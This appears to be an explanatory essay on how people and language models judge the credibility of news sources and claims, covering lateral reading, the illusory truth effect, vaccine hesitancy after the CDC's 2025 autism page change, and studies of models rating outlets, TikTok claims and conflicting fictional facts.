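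Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar page to find out what others say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University, who popularised the term, watched professional fact-checkers, historians and undergraduates evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and examine features its owner controls, such as the logo, the design and the "About" text. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to search for the organisation behind the site, and they reached sounder conclusions in less time. A parent looking at a polished vaccine site can probably judge it better by taking a minute to find out who runs it than by reading it for ten minutes.

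It is less clear how many people do this. When Italian respondents to *A Survey on the Criteria Used to Judge (Fake) News* described what makes them judge a story to be fake, about 88% mentioned unusual or superfluous details, 40% the reliability of the source, and 36% looking for confirmation elsewhere. People may describe better habits than they have, so the share who check could be lower. Confidence in one's own checking also isn't much of a guide to how one judges news. Upper secondary students in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* who felt more confident in their ability to evaluate sources did not rate either true or false news significantly differently from the rest.

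### Telling true news from false

Pfänder and Altay combined the results of 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. The false stories nearly always came from fact-checking sites, which had already identified them as false.

They calculated two scores. Let *T* be the average accuracy rating that people give to true news and *F* the average they give to false news, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Then:

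- discernment = *T* − *F*
- scepticism bias = (1 − *T*) − *F*

Discernment is the gap between the two averages. Scepticism bias is the error on true news minus the error on false news, so it is positive when people doubt true stories more than they believe false ones. Pfänder and Altay show why both measures are needed with an example in which one group accepts 50% of true stories and 20% of false ones, and another accepts 80% and 50%. Both groups have a discernment of 0.3, but the first has a scepticism bias of 0.3 and the second of −0.3. If the stories were about vaccines, the first group would reject half of the true information, and the second would accept half of the false rumours.

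Across all the studies, people rated true news well above false news. The average gap was 1.12 standard deviations, which is large by the conventions of psychology, and 298 of the 303 estimates were in the same direction. The scepticism bias was also positive but smaller, at 0.32. Among the 42,074 people whose individual ratings Pfänder and Altay had, about 80% rated true news higher than false news on average.

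Showing people the source of a story seemed to make no difference to their discernment, which was slightly but not significantly lower in the studies that displayed the source. This counts against the idea that people judge news mainly by where it comes from. But the comparison is between separate studies, which may have differed in other ways, so it is weak evidence of how a given reader would judge a story with the publisher's name hidden.

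Participants were about as good at telling true stories from false ones when the stories clashed with their political views as when they matched them, but they rated the clashing stories as less accurate, whether true or false. They were not noticeably gullible about stories that favoured their own side.

People may do worse outside these studies for two reasons. First, asking someone to rate a headline's accuracy makes her think about accuracy, which she may not do while scrolling. Second, discernment depends on the choice of stories. It was lower in the three papers that used headlines collected automatically from news outlets and had people rate them soon after publication. People in those studies also leaned towards believing false stories instead of doubting true ones. A parent often sees a vaccine rumour before any fact-checker has dealt with it, so her situation may be closer to the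 one in those three papers than in the other 64.

On the other hand, Pfänder and Altay suggest that people may protect themselves mostly by avoiding outlets with bad reputations. Someone who never opens a hoax site doesn't need to be good at spotting its hoaxes, and an experiment that shows her the hoax wouldn't measure how well she avoids such sites.

### Why repetition feels like evidence

Psychologists have long studied the illusory truth effect, the human counterpart of repetition bias in language models. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate some of them mixed with new ones. Researchers measure the effect as the difference between the average ratings of the repeated and new statements. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis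 of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, the effect occurs across groups of people and kinds of content. Earlier studies found it in people from 5 to 80 years old, and it seems to occur whatever the source of the information.

The effect can last for weeks. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and found it each time. Across all four tests, repeated statements averaged 4.52 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.14. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people some statements as many as 27 times. Ratings kept rising with repetition, but the second encounter raised them the most.

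The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since ease and truth often go together in everyday life. But a statement can also be easy to process because someone has repeated it or printed it in a more readable colour. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its cause. One could call this a failure of source monitoring, in which people lose track of where a feeling came from.

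Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating false statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" made people rate them as more true, even when they knew better. Researchers had assumed for years that knowledge prevented this. Fazio and colleagues estimated what participants knew from earlier data on how many people know each fact, and from a knowledge test given afterwards. In a second experiment, they used a statistical model to separate answers based on knowledge from answers based on how easy a statement was to process. They concluded that people sometimes rely on this ease even when they have the relevant knowledge, which they call knowledge neglect.

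Bowes and Fazio (2026) report in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* that later research found the effect with very implausible statements too. So a parent who could explain why the autism claim is wrong might still find it more plausible the fifth time she sees it, though probably only a little. The gap in Henderson and colleagues' experiment was less than half a point on a seven-point scale, far too small to turn a firm disbeliever into a believer. It could matter more for someone who was undecided.

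Knowledge neglect is a failure of control in the sense used earlier, because the person has the information she needs but doesn't act on it.

### Overconfidence and opposition to vaccines

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the supposed tendency of people who know the least about a subject to overestimate their knowledge the most, because they don't know enough to see what they are missing. It is a popular explanation of opposition to vaccines, but the evidence for it is mixed.

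In the best-known study, described in *Vaccine opponents think they know more than medical experts. Why is that?* (2018), Motta, Sylvester and Callaghan asked American adults in December 2017 to compare their own knowledge of the causes of autism with that of doctors and scientists. The journal article *Knowing less but presuming more* (2018) reports a sample of 1,310. About a third of respondents thought they knew at least as much as the experts. This share was 62% among those who did worst on a test of autism knowledge and 15% among those who did best.

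People who thought they knew more than medical experts were more likely than others to trust celebrities and other non-experts for information about vaccines. They were also more likely to strongly support letting parents send unvaccinated children to public school (30%, compared with 16% of the others).

Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, found a similar pattern for several subjects. Dolan (2022), in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*, describes how they did it. In the first two studies, 3,249 American adults each gave an opinion on one of seven issues, including vaccination, evolution and nuclear power. They rated their own understanding of it and then answered 34 true-or-false questions about science in general, such as whether all insects have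 eight legs. The more strongly people opposed the scientific consensus, the better they thought they understood the issue and the worse they did on the questions. (Climate change was an exception.)

In another of the studies, participants could bet on scoring above average, and opponents of the consensus tended to earn less, which makes it harder to dismiss their high self-ratings as bravado. In July 2020, months before the public could get a COVID-19 vaccine, Light and colleagues also asked 501 people how well they understood how such a vaccine would work. Those least willing to be vaccinated tended to claim the most understanding but to know less about science and the disease.

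McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, object to much of this research. Many studies measure overconfidence by subtracting a person's test score from her estimate of her own knowledge. They show how this can mislead, using a study of 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz on COVID-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their knowledge at around 7 out of 10. Subtraction makes the bottom quarter look 35 percentage points overconfident and the top quarter only 15, even though their self-ratings were about the same. When the researchers asked about individual answers, the bottom quarter was considerably less certain than the top quarter.

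If everyone had rated themselves alike, Motta and colleagues' 62% and 15% would have been equal, so this can't explain their main result. A more serious objection to their study is that its knowledge test included a question about the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism, so anyone who believed in the link automatically lost marks. McIntosh and colleagues argue that the study partly measured the same attitude twice. Light and colleagues' questions about insects and planets don't have this problem.

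In January 2022, McIntosh and colleagues gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false questions, mostly about viruses and vaccines, with a few on probability. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a four-point scale. The researchers gave equal weight to each person's average confidence when right and when wrong, so that having more right answers would not by itself make someone seem more confident.

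People who were more sceptical about COVID-19 knew somewhat less, as in the earlier research. But they were also slightly less confident (a weak correlation of −0.12). The people with the lowest scores had low confidence in nearly all their answers, including the correct ones. They seemed to know that they didn't know much, but not which answers to doubt, so they had poor metacognitive sensitivity without being especially overconfident.

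The two sets of findings may both be right, because the researchers asked different questions. Light and colleagues asked people how well they understood a disputed subject, while McIntosh and colleagues asked how sure people were of particular facts. Someone might feel that she understands vaccines thoroughly and still be unsure whether mosquitoes spread Zika. The samples also differed. Only 4% of McIntosh and colleagues' participants scored on the sceptical side of the scale, while Light and colleagues' strongest claim is about the most extreme opponents. Some committed campaigners may fit the picture of the arrogant sceptic, but the much larger number of people with mild doubts do not seem to.

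### When the CDC changed its page

Those mild doubts became more important on 19 November 2025, when the CDC changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had previously said there was no link. According to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026), the agency now called "vaccines do not cause autism" a claim not based on evidence, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also alleged that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

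The leadership had changed, but the research on vaccines and autism had not. Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* cites a 2019 study of more than 657,000 children that found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked*, from the pro-science advocacy group ACSH, reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, confirmed he had personally ordered the new wording. The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed at the top of the page with an asterisk, reportedly because of a promise to a senator. A parent who read only the heading could have come away with the opposite impression from one who read the text below it.

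Many Americans were undecided before this happened. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025), from a health policy research organisation, reports an April 2025 poll in which 63% of adults said they had come across the false claim that there is proof the MMR vaccine causes autism, though fewer than 5% considered it "definitely true". Most people called it "probably true" or "probably false", and KFF calls this group the "muddled middle". Parents who endorsed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccinations as parents who rejected such claims.

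The psychologist Robert Böhm and colleagues tested the effect of the new wording in an experiment published in *Science* in April 2026. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. One read the old CDC statement, one read the new one, and a control group read neither. *Words matter*, from the infectious disease research centre CIDRAP, reports that participants then used a seven-point scale to give their views on vaccines, science and government.

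People who read the new statement thought side effects were more likely, felt less certain that vaccines were safe, and were less inclined to get vaccinated. LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* reports that they also became more sympathetic to typical ways of denying science, such as quoting studies selectively or demanding unrealistic amounts of evidence. The effect was similar across political affiliations. Böhm and colleagues measured intentions after a single reading, so the experiment can't show how many children will miss a vaccination.

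The new statement also reduced trust in the CDC, yet readers moved towards what it suggested. Some may have accepted the doubt it raised without asking whether a source they now trusted less gave them good reason to. Others may have reasoned, sensibly, that if the CDC was unreliable then its vaccine recommendations were too. These explanations call for different remedies, and the reported results don't distinguish between them.

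A source's credibility depends on its identity, record and expertise, and until that November all three were reasons to trust the CDC. A reader who relied on them alone would have accepted the new statement. To judge it better, she would have had to notice that the agency had reversed its position and ask why. New data would have been a good reason to accept the change, but the agency had new leadership and no new data, which was a reason to consult other sources.

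She could also have examined the argument. A study of vaccines and autism estimates the difference in autism rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, with a margin of error. More data makes the margin smaller but never removes it, so researchers can't completely rule out a tiny effect. By the same standard, nobody could say that carrots don't cause autism. The words "not ruled out" can therefore be accurate but give readers almost no information about how likely the harm is.

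Most parents won't reason about margins of error, but they can read laterally, checking what other sources say. Medical organisations such as the American Academy of Pediatrics still publish their own vaccine guidance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* warns that the public can no longer assume that the CDC and major health organisations agree. It also reports that more people would accept vaccine safety advice from the American Medical Association (AMA) than from the CDC, so at least part of the public seems to have adjusted to this change.

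The researchers interviewed for The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025) disagreed about how far distrust of the CDC should extend. Maureen Durkin, an epidemiologist, thought that most of the agency's other information on autism was still accurate. David Mandell, who directs the Penn Center for Mental Health, said that the public could no longer trust what the agency publishes, even though well-qualified scientists still worked there. Eric Fombonne, an emeritus professor of psychiatry, would accept new CDC findings only if its scientists had committed to their analysis in advance and released all the data. He could then check the evidence himself instead of relying on the agency's reputation, but few parents have the training to do this.

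Kennedy had already replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines in June 2025, and the agency overhauled its childhood vaccination schedule in early 2026. A parent who had decided to doubt only the CDC's autism page would have needed to reconsider. Distrusting everything the CDC publishes would also be a mistake, because she would lose a great deal of sound information about measles. No single reputation score can describe an institution that is reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Being more suspicious does not necessarily improve judgement either. Among the upper secondary students mentioned earlier, those who scored high on "actively open-minded thinking" gave lower ratings to true news as well as false.

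### How people judge chatbots

A chatbot is an unusual source for people used to judging other people and institutions. It has no professional reputation like a doctor's, and it can give sound and invented answers in the same friendly tone. If people take that tone as a sign of competence or goodwill, their epistemic vigilance may fail.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested this in a 2026 experiment, described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared list, and the chatbot gave a false answer, in a more conversational style for some participants than for others. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

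Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even when the information was absurd. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style weakening what they call the "negative machine heuristic", people's tendency to assume that machines lack intuition and a human touch. Sundar adds that an answer phrased for a person's own question seems tailored to it.

Because every answer was false, the experiment doesn't show whether conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. It may just make them trust all answers more, including correct advice to have a child vaccinated. In Pfänder and Altay's terms, Liao and Sundar found less scepticism but didn't measure discernment. To measure it, they would need to give some participants true answers in both styles.

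The researchers also tested ways to make people more careful. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them had to press it before continuing, while the rest could ignore it. A final group had neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims.

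When the button was optional, some of that difference may have existed beforehand, since people who already had doubts were probably more likely to press it. The check also spared users most of the work of lateral reading, because they didn't have to think of a search or decide which results to believe. Even so, more than half of the participants who were offered the check didn't use it.

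## How well models rate the credibility of sources

People who don't check a chatbot's answer elsewhere can still ask it whether a website is trustworthy. Several teams have asked models to rate news outlets, from a few dozen to several thousand, and compared the results with professionals' ratings. The models' ratings mostly match the professionals' for the best and worst outlets, but how the models produce them is much less clear.

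### Six models and 2,286 news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) took the outlets for *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* from the database of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. They chose 7,715 English-language outlets from five English-speaking countries and tried to download the homepages. Many sites no longer existed or blocked automatic downloads. All six models rated 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard considered 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

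The six models were Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the older Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. All are now well behind the strongest systems. Each model received the text of one homepage at a time and had to classify the outlet as reliable or unreliable. The instructions didn't define either word.

When NewsGuard considered an outlet unreliable, the models agreed in 85% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. They did worse on reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Some of these errors may come from the set-up, because NewsGuard looks at whether an outlet corrects its mistakes and says who owns it, and a homepage often doesn't show either.

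Loru and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates outlets for accuracy and political leaning, on the 916 outlets that both had rated. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets that MBFC gave high or low credibility. Of the outlets with medium credibility, GPT-4o mini rated 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash divided them more evenly. Neither of the two available labels was correct for a medium-credibility outlet, so these figures mainly show which label each model favoured in unclear cases. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick tended towards distrust, much as people do when they rate news stories.

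### What the expert ratings measure

Agreement with NewsGuard is good evidence of a model's judgement only to the extent that NewsGuard's ratings are reliable. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023; a later version tests models from 2024) gives some reason to trust them. It describes an earlier comparison of six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's, which were highly consistent. But this could also mean that the raters share the same standards. Those standards mostly concern how an outlet works, such as whether it publishes corrections, and an outlet can follow good procedures and still get a story wrong.

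The ratings also apply to whole websites. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), for example, grades the sites that models cite using NewsGuard's scores, which give each domain a single rating from 0 to 100. A single rating is a poor measure of a site as uneven as the CDC's.

Another problem is that models may have read the experts' ratings during training. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, gave Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss 120B the names of 27 American and 20 German outlets. They compared the models' credibility ratings with MBFC's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the outlets in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.84 for the American outlets and between 0.86 and 0.93 for the German ones.

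Those figures are high, but GPT-oss named a rating service such as MBFC in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so occasionally. These mentions show that the models had been exposed to such services, but not that they had memorised the ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had based their ratings on what many sources said about an outlet or had simply repeated MBFC's, and either could produce high figures.

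NewsGuard has since announced that its ratings of more than 13,000 sites now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. These may well be more useful to the parent than a better guess by the model, because she can see the experts' opinion directly.

### Why right-leaning outlets fare worse

Among the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models in Loru and colleagues' study rated right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers checked this by repeatedly sampling 40 outlets for each combination of political leaning and reliability, so that the most common kinds of outlet wouldn't dominate the result.

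The researchers suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so models mark down legitimate conservative journalism that uses some of the same words. They don't think the models hold partisan opinions. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, Sapienza University's press release about the study, gives a slightly different explanation: academic and journalistic writing treats some political positions more critically, and models reproduce the pattern.

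Wenzel Neves and colleagues propose that models lean left because experts do. In their American data, MBFC's credibility ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the same outlets and at −0.47 with Republicans', though the second correlation was not statistically significant. If a model copied MBFC's ratings perfectly, its ratings would therefore match Democrats' trust more closely than Republicans'.

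This may explain why models resemble one political camp more than another, but it can't fully explain Loru and colleagues' result. They counted errors against NewsGuard's own labels, so a model that copied NewsGuard perfectly would make none, on the left or the right.

Strictness might explain part of the apparent left lean. If the right-leaning outlets in the reliable group tended to have lower NewsGuard scores, a stricter model would reject more of them even if it had no political bias. Yang and Menczer dealt with this better by subtracting the experts' numerical rating of each outlet from the model's. Seven of their nine models still favoured left-leaning outlets, so the models of 2024 probably did lean left, beyond any lean they took from the experts.

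The political lean of the ratings was also easy to change. When Yang and Menczer told a model that it was a Republican, its ratings shifted towards right-leaning outlets, and telling it that it was a Democrat shifted most models' ratings to the left. Models told that they were Independents gave the least biased ratings, which were usually also closer to the experts'. A chatbot that adapts to its user's politics might therefore rate the same newspaper differently for users with different politics.

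### Do the models' reasons show how they decide?

Loru and colleagues make a more ambitious claim about how the models reach their ratings. They asked each model for three sets of keywords: its reasons for the label, the words on the homepage that had mattered most, and a summary of the content. The reasons for trusting an outlet included words about neutrality, transparency and factual reporting. For unreliable outlets, typical reasons were "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias", and the important words on the page included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". The summaries for the two groups overlapped substantially, which suggests the outlets covered similar subjects in different ways.

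From this and other evidence, they infer that models may rely on associations between words instead of reasoning about the outlet. The earlier version, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), makes a stronger claim, that lexical associations and statistical priors "replace contextual reasoning". The published article says that models "may rely" on them. Sapienza's press release, issued two days after the article, again makes the stronger claim, that models work by "lexical associations, not critical reasoning".

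The keywords can't support the stronger claim. A model that had carefully evaluated a hoax site would also give "misinformation" as its reason, since the word nearly restates the verdict. A model can also produce a keyword that fits its label without the keyword having influenced the label. For example, "vaccines" was among the words associated with unreliable outlets. The models may have marked outlets down for mentioning vaccines, which would lower the ratings of honest medical sites too, or hoax sites may mention vaccines a lot and the models recognised them by other means. To find out, the researchers would have had to add the word to a homepage, or remove it, and see whether the rating changed.

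Loru and colleagues' better evidence comes from a test in which the models saw only an outlet's web address. They scored the results with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of outlets deserving a label that receive it. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 with the homepage to 0.78 without it, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. GPT-4o mini evidently relied mostly on what it had learned about the outlets in training, while Gemini seems to have made more use of the page.

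This shows that a good rating doesn't prove a model has examined the content. But the model wasn't necessarily matching words, since a librarian could also rate the BBC from its address.

### People and models following the same steps

The researchers then had people and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash carry out the same procedure. They gave 50 Italian adults with no training in assessing credibility a list of six criteria and asked them to choose and rank five. Each person then browsed six Italian news sites, reading up to two articles on each, scored each site on the chosen criteria, and judged it reliable or unreliable. Among the agents, one chose the criteria, two fetched the pages, five scored one criterion each, and another gave the verdict.

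Participants rated 37 sites, but some of these blocked the agents, so the comparison covers 27. The agents recognised every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable but were less accurate on the reliable ones. People's ratings were almost unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents also rejected 77% of the sites that people accepted.

Both people and agents nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked transparency about ownership among their top three criteria, as a professional fact-checker might, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

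Loru and colleagues say that when people put accuracy first, the choice "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", but when models do, it appears to come from patterns learned in training. The experiment doesn't justify this distinction, because both people and models chose their criteria before reading any pages. Their choices show which criteria sound important, not which ones determined the verdict. People's accounts of their own judgement deserve the same suspicion as a model's keywords. Many Italians in the survey mentioned earlier said they go by the source, yet showing people the source didn't seem to improve their ratings.

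The participants' results also slightly weaken the contrast between models and people. The participants were supposed to represent contextual reasoning, but they did no better than chance at the task. They also favoured style over ownership, so if the models were judging by surface features, the participants were too.

People in general may do better than these 50 did. Wenzel Neves and colleagues report that the American public's average trust in outlets correlates at 0.70 with MBFC's ratings, and the German public's at 0.77. Those surveys averaged many people's views of well-known outlets, whereas each site in the Italian experiment received only about eight ratings. The experiment also can't show whether people suspend judgement where models don't, because everyone had to answer yes or no.

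### Is reputation a fair basis for a rating?

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested how a newspaper's name affects the credibility ratings given by vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Liao and Cao made screenshots of six neutral news articles, changed only the newspaper's name at the top, and asked the models whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source.

They measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no". For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their average result corresponds to a probability of about 0.998 when the articles carried the name of *The New York Times* and 0.01 when the same articles carried that of the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid. The model's ordering of the eight newspapers was close to MBFC's, with a correlation of 0.88, although with so few newspapers the true figure could be far lower. The model mistakenly rated the *Daily Mail* favourably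 and placed it above the *Daily Mirror*, which MBFC rates higher.

So the name alone can drive the rating. Since the question was about the source, that is hardly a fault, and Liao and Cao themselves consider most of the effect warranted. (Whether a name should outweigh warning signs in the article is a different matter, as is whether a model that rates a source badly will also ignore its claims.)

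Most people rely on reputation too. A parent can't audit the BBC's corrections, so she depends on others who have checked, as fact-checkers do when they read laterally. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise the descriptions of an outlet in their training text. If so, a rating is a sort of lateral reading done in advance. It isn't illegitimate merely because the model learned it from words, since most of what a librarian knows about newspapers she has never visited also came from words.

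It matters more whether the reputation belongs to the right outlet and is still deserved. In Yang and Menczer's study, five of the nine models rated aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as if it belonged to the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org. A model trained before November 2025 would probably rate the CDC's vaccine pages by the reputation they had before the agency changed its position on autism. Yang and Menczer add that someone could get news sites rated favourably by publishing fake reviews for models to learn from.

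Yang and Menczer gave models the names of 7,523 websites to rate and told them to say when they could not identify one. Within each company's range, the larger models declined to rate sites more often, especially obscure ones, and the smaller models made more errors, including rating sites they had failed to identify. Declining is closer to metacognition than rating is, because it requires the model to detect a gap in its own knowledge.

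The nine models also agreed with one another (average correlation 0.79) much more than with the experts (0.50). Yang and Menczer suggest this is because the models probably learned from much of the same text. A parent who asks three chatbots the same question may therefore get something closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

### Rating claims instead of outlets

Reputation is little help with a stranger's video on TikTok. There the model has to judge what the stranger says.

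For *Accuracy of Autism-Related TikTok Information in Italian*, Carollo, Fong and colleagues (2026) extracted 408 statements about autism from 148 videos. Three clinical experts, all co-authors, independently classified each statement as accurate, overgeneralized or inaccurate. An overgeneralized statement applies one person's experience to everyone, such as "Autistic people are afraid of going to concerts". The researchers used the middle of the three ratings as the correct answer. They then gave the same definitions to two models they call ChatGPT 4.0 mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, starting a new chat for each statement.

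ChatGPT matched the experts on 75% of the statements and Gemini on 71%, which makes them look almost equally good. But the experts considered 70% of the statements accurate, so a program that printed "accurate" every time would have scored 70%. Cohen's kappa, usually written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

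Gemini rated 85% of the statements accurate, and the experts rated 70% accurate. If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "accurate" about 59% of the time, and chance matches on the other two labels bring expected agreement (*p*ₑ) to 0.620. Observed agreement (*p*ₒ) was 0.713, so kappa is 0.093 divided by 0.380, or about 0.25. The same calculation gives ChatGPT about 0.5. Raw agreement differed by only four points, but Gemini's kappa is about half of ChatGPT's because most of Gemini's matches came from rating so many statements accurate.

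Carollo and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for a near miss such as "overgeneralized" instead of "inaccurate". They report 0.58 for ChatGPT and 0.29 for Gemini, which are "moderate" and "fair" by a common convention. Calculating kappa from their printed counts with the usual linear weights gives lower values, roughly 0.48 and 0.25, but these are still in the same two categories.

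A kappa of 0.58 is within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. Their pairwise kappas ran from 0.40 to 0.64, with an average of 0.52. But the overall figure doesn't show how often the models missed inaccurate statements, the errors that would worry a parent most. Of the 38 statements that the experts judged inaccurate, ChatGPT identified 10 and called 12 accurate, while Gemini identified 4 and called 21 accurate. The experts also had trouble identifying these statements. One identified only 32% of them, even though that expert's own ratings helped determine which statements counted as inaccurate.

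Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, compared how four older OpenAI models and students at the University of Bristol judged about 60 social media posts that fact-checkers had already assessed. In the paper's summary, the students were more accurate, at 70.1% against 67.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. In a later table, GPT-4 Turbo reached 72.1% when prompted to reason step by step, a lead over the students of one or two posts.

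Neither score is impressive, because labelling every post as misinformation would have scored 88%, the share of misinformation that Wojtczak and colleagues report. Their other figures imply a share of about 72%, but even then the constant answer would have equalled the best model and beaten the students. The students flagged almost every post, and the posts they flagged were no more likely to be misinformation than the rest of the sample. The researchers had also chosen the final panel of 18 partly for how well its members matched the fact-checkers, which gave people an advantage.

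One post promoted raw vegetable juice as a treatment for serious illness. The students tended to flag it because they worried that readers might avoid proper medical care, while the models treated it as a personal story. When judging a poster's intent, GPT-4 Turbo matched the panel only 24% of the time, though the panel's own members agreed with its majority only about 60% of the time.

### Newer models

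The models in those two studies date from 2023 and 2024. Tests of newer models suggest that their agreement with people depends heavily on how clearly the task is defined.

In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether chatbot answers followed research integrity norms, using the same explicit rules as three human raters. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.86 and 0.87, about the same as those between the human raters. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models assessed chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The kappa between their majority vote and the human consensus was 0.74 overall, but it ranged from 0.34 for whether a reply embellished what the user had said to 0.97 for whether it failed to refer the user for help.

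These studies are about chatbot replies rather than sources, and "trustworthy" is a much vaguer standard than whether a referral is missing. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two people rated the trustworthiness of 180 claims and gave the same rating 46% of the time (kappa = 0.35), so no model could agree closely with both.

A model can also disagree with people mainly because it is more generous. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), two people and three models scored 73 claims from AI research tools on a five-point scale. GPT-5 matched the first person's score exactly on 56% of the claims, and the second person did so on 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on only 19%. But its scores were consistently higher, and it still ranked the claims in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.51, so the 19% understates how well it can compare two claims.

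*Label Over Logic?* (2026) had people, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the logic of the same comments on news headlines. Information about the source swayed the models' ratings less than people's. The newer models did better than people in this respect, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

Most tests of chatbots with web access have examined their answers without asking them to rate sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states and did better than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the search engines, but still rejected the false stories more often than not.

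## Whether a source's credibility changes what a model answers

A model's ability to rate sources helps a parent only if it affects the answer she gets. To find out whether it does, researchers give models conflicting information, vary who it comes from, and see whether the answer changes.

### A test with invented facts

Real facts make this effect hard to test. If a model sides with the CDC over a forum about the measles vaccine, it may be responding to the CDC's name, or it may have learned the same claim in training. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by using only fictional facts. They took 373 made-up people, buildings, events and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Both versions in each pair were equally plausible, and no model could have learned either in training.

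The sources were fictional too. They were government agencies (such as the civil registry of an imaginary place), newspapers (with names like "The Herald" attached to an imaginary town), private individuals with common American names, and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505.

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model received two conflicting tables, a question and two possible answers, labelled A and B. The researchers didn't have the model write anything. They read the probability it gave to each letter, first with no sources named and then with a source attached to each table. Their measure of source preference is the difference:

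SP = P(A | *C*′) − P(A | *C*)

Here *C* is the input without sources and *C*′ is the same input with them.

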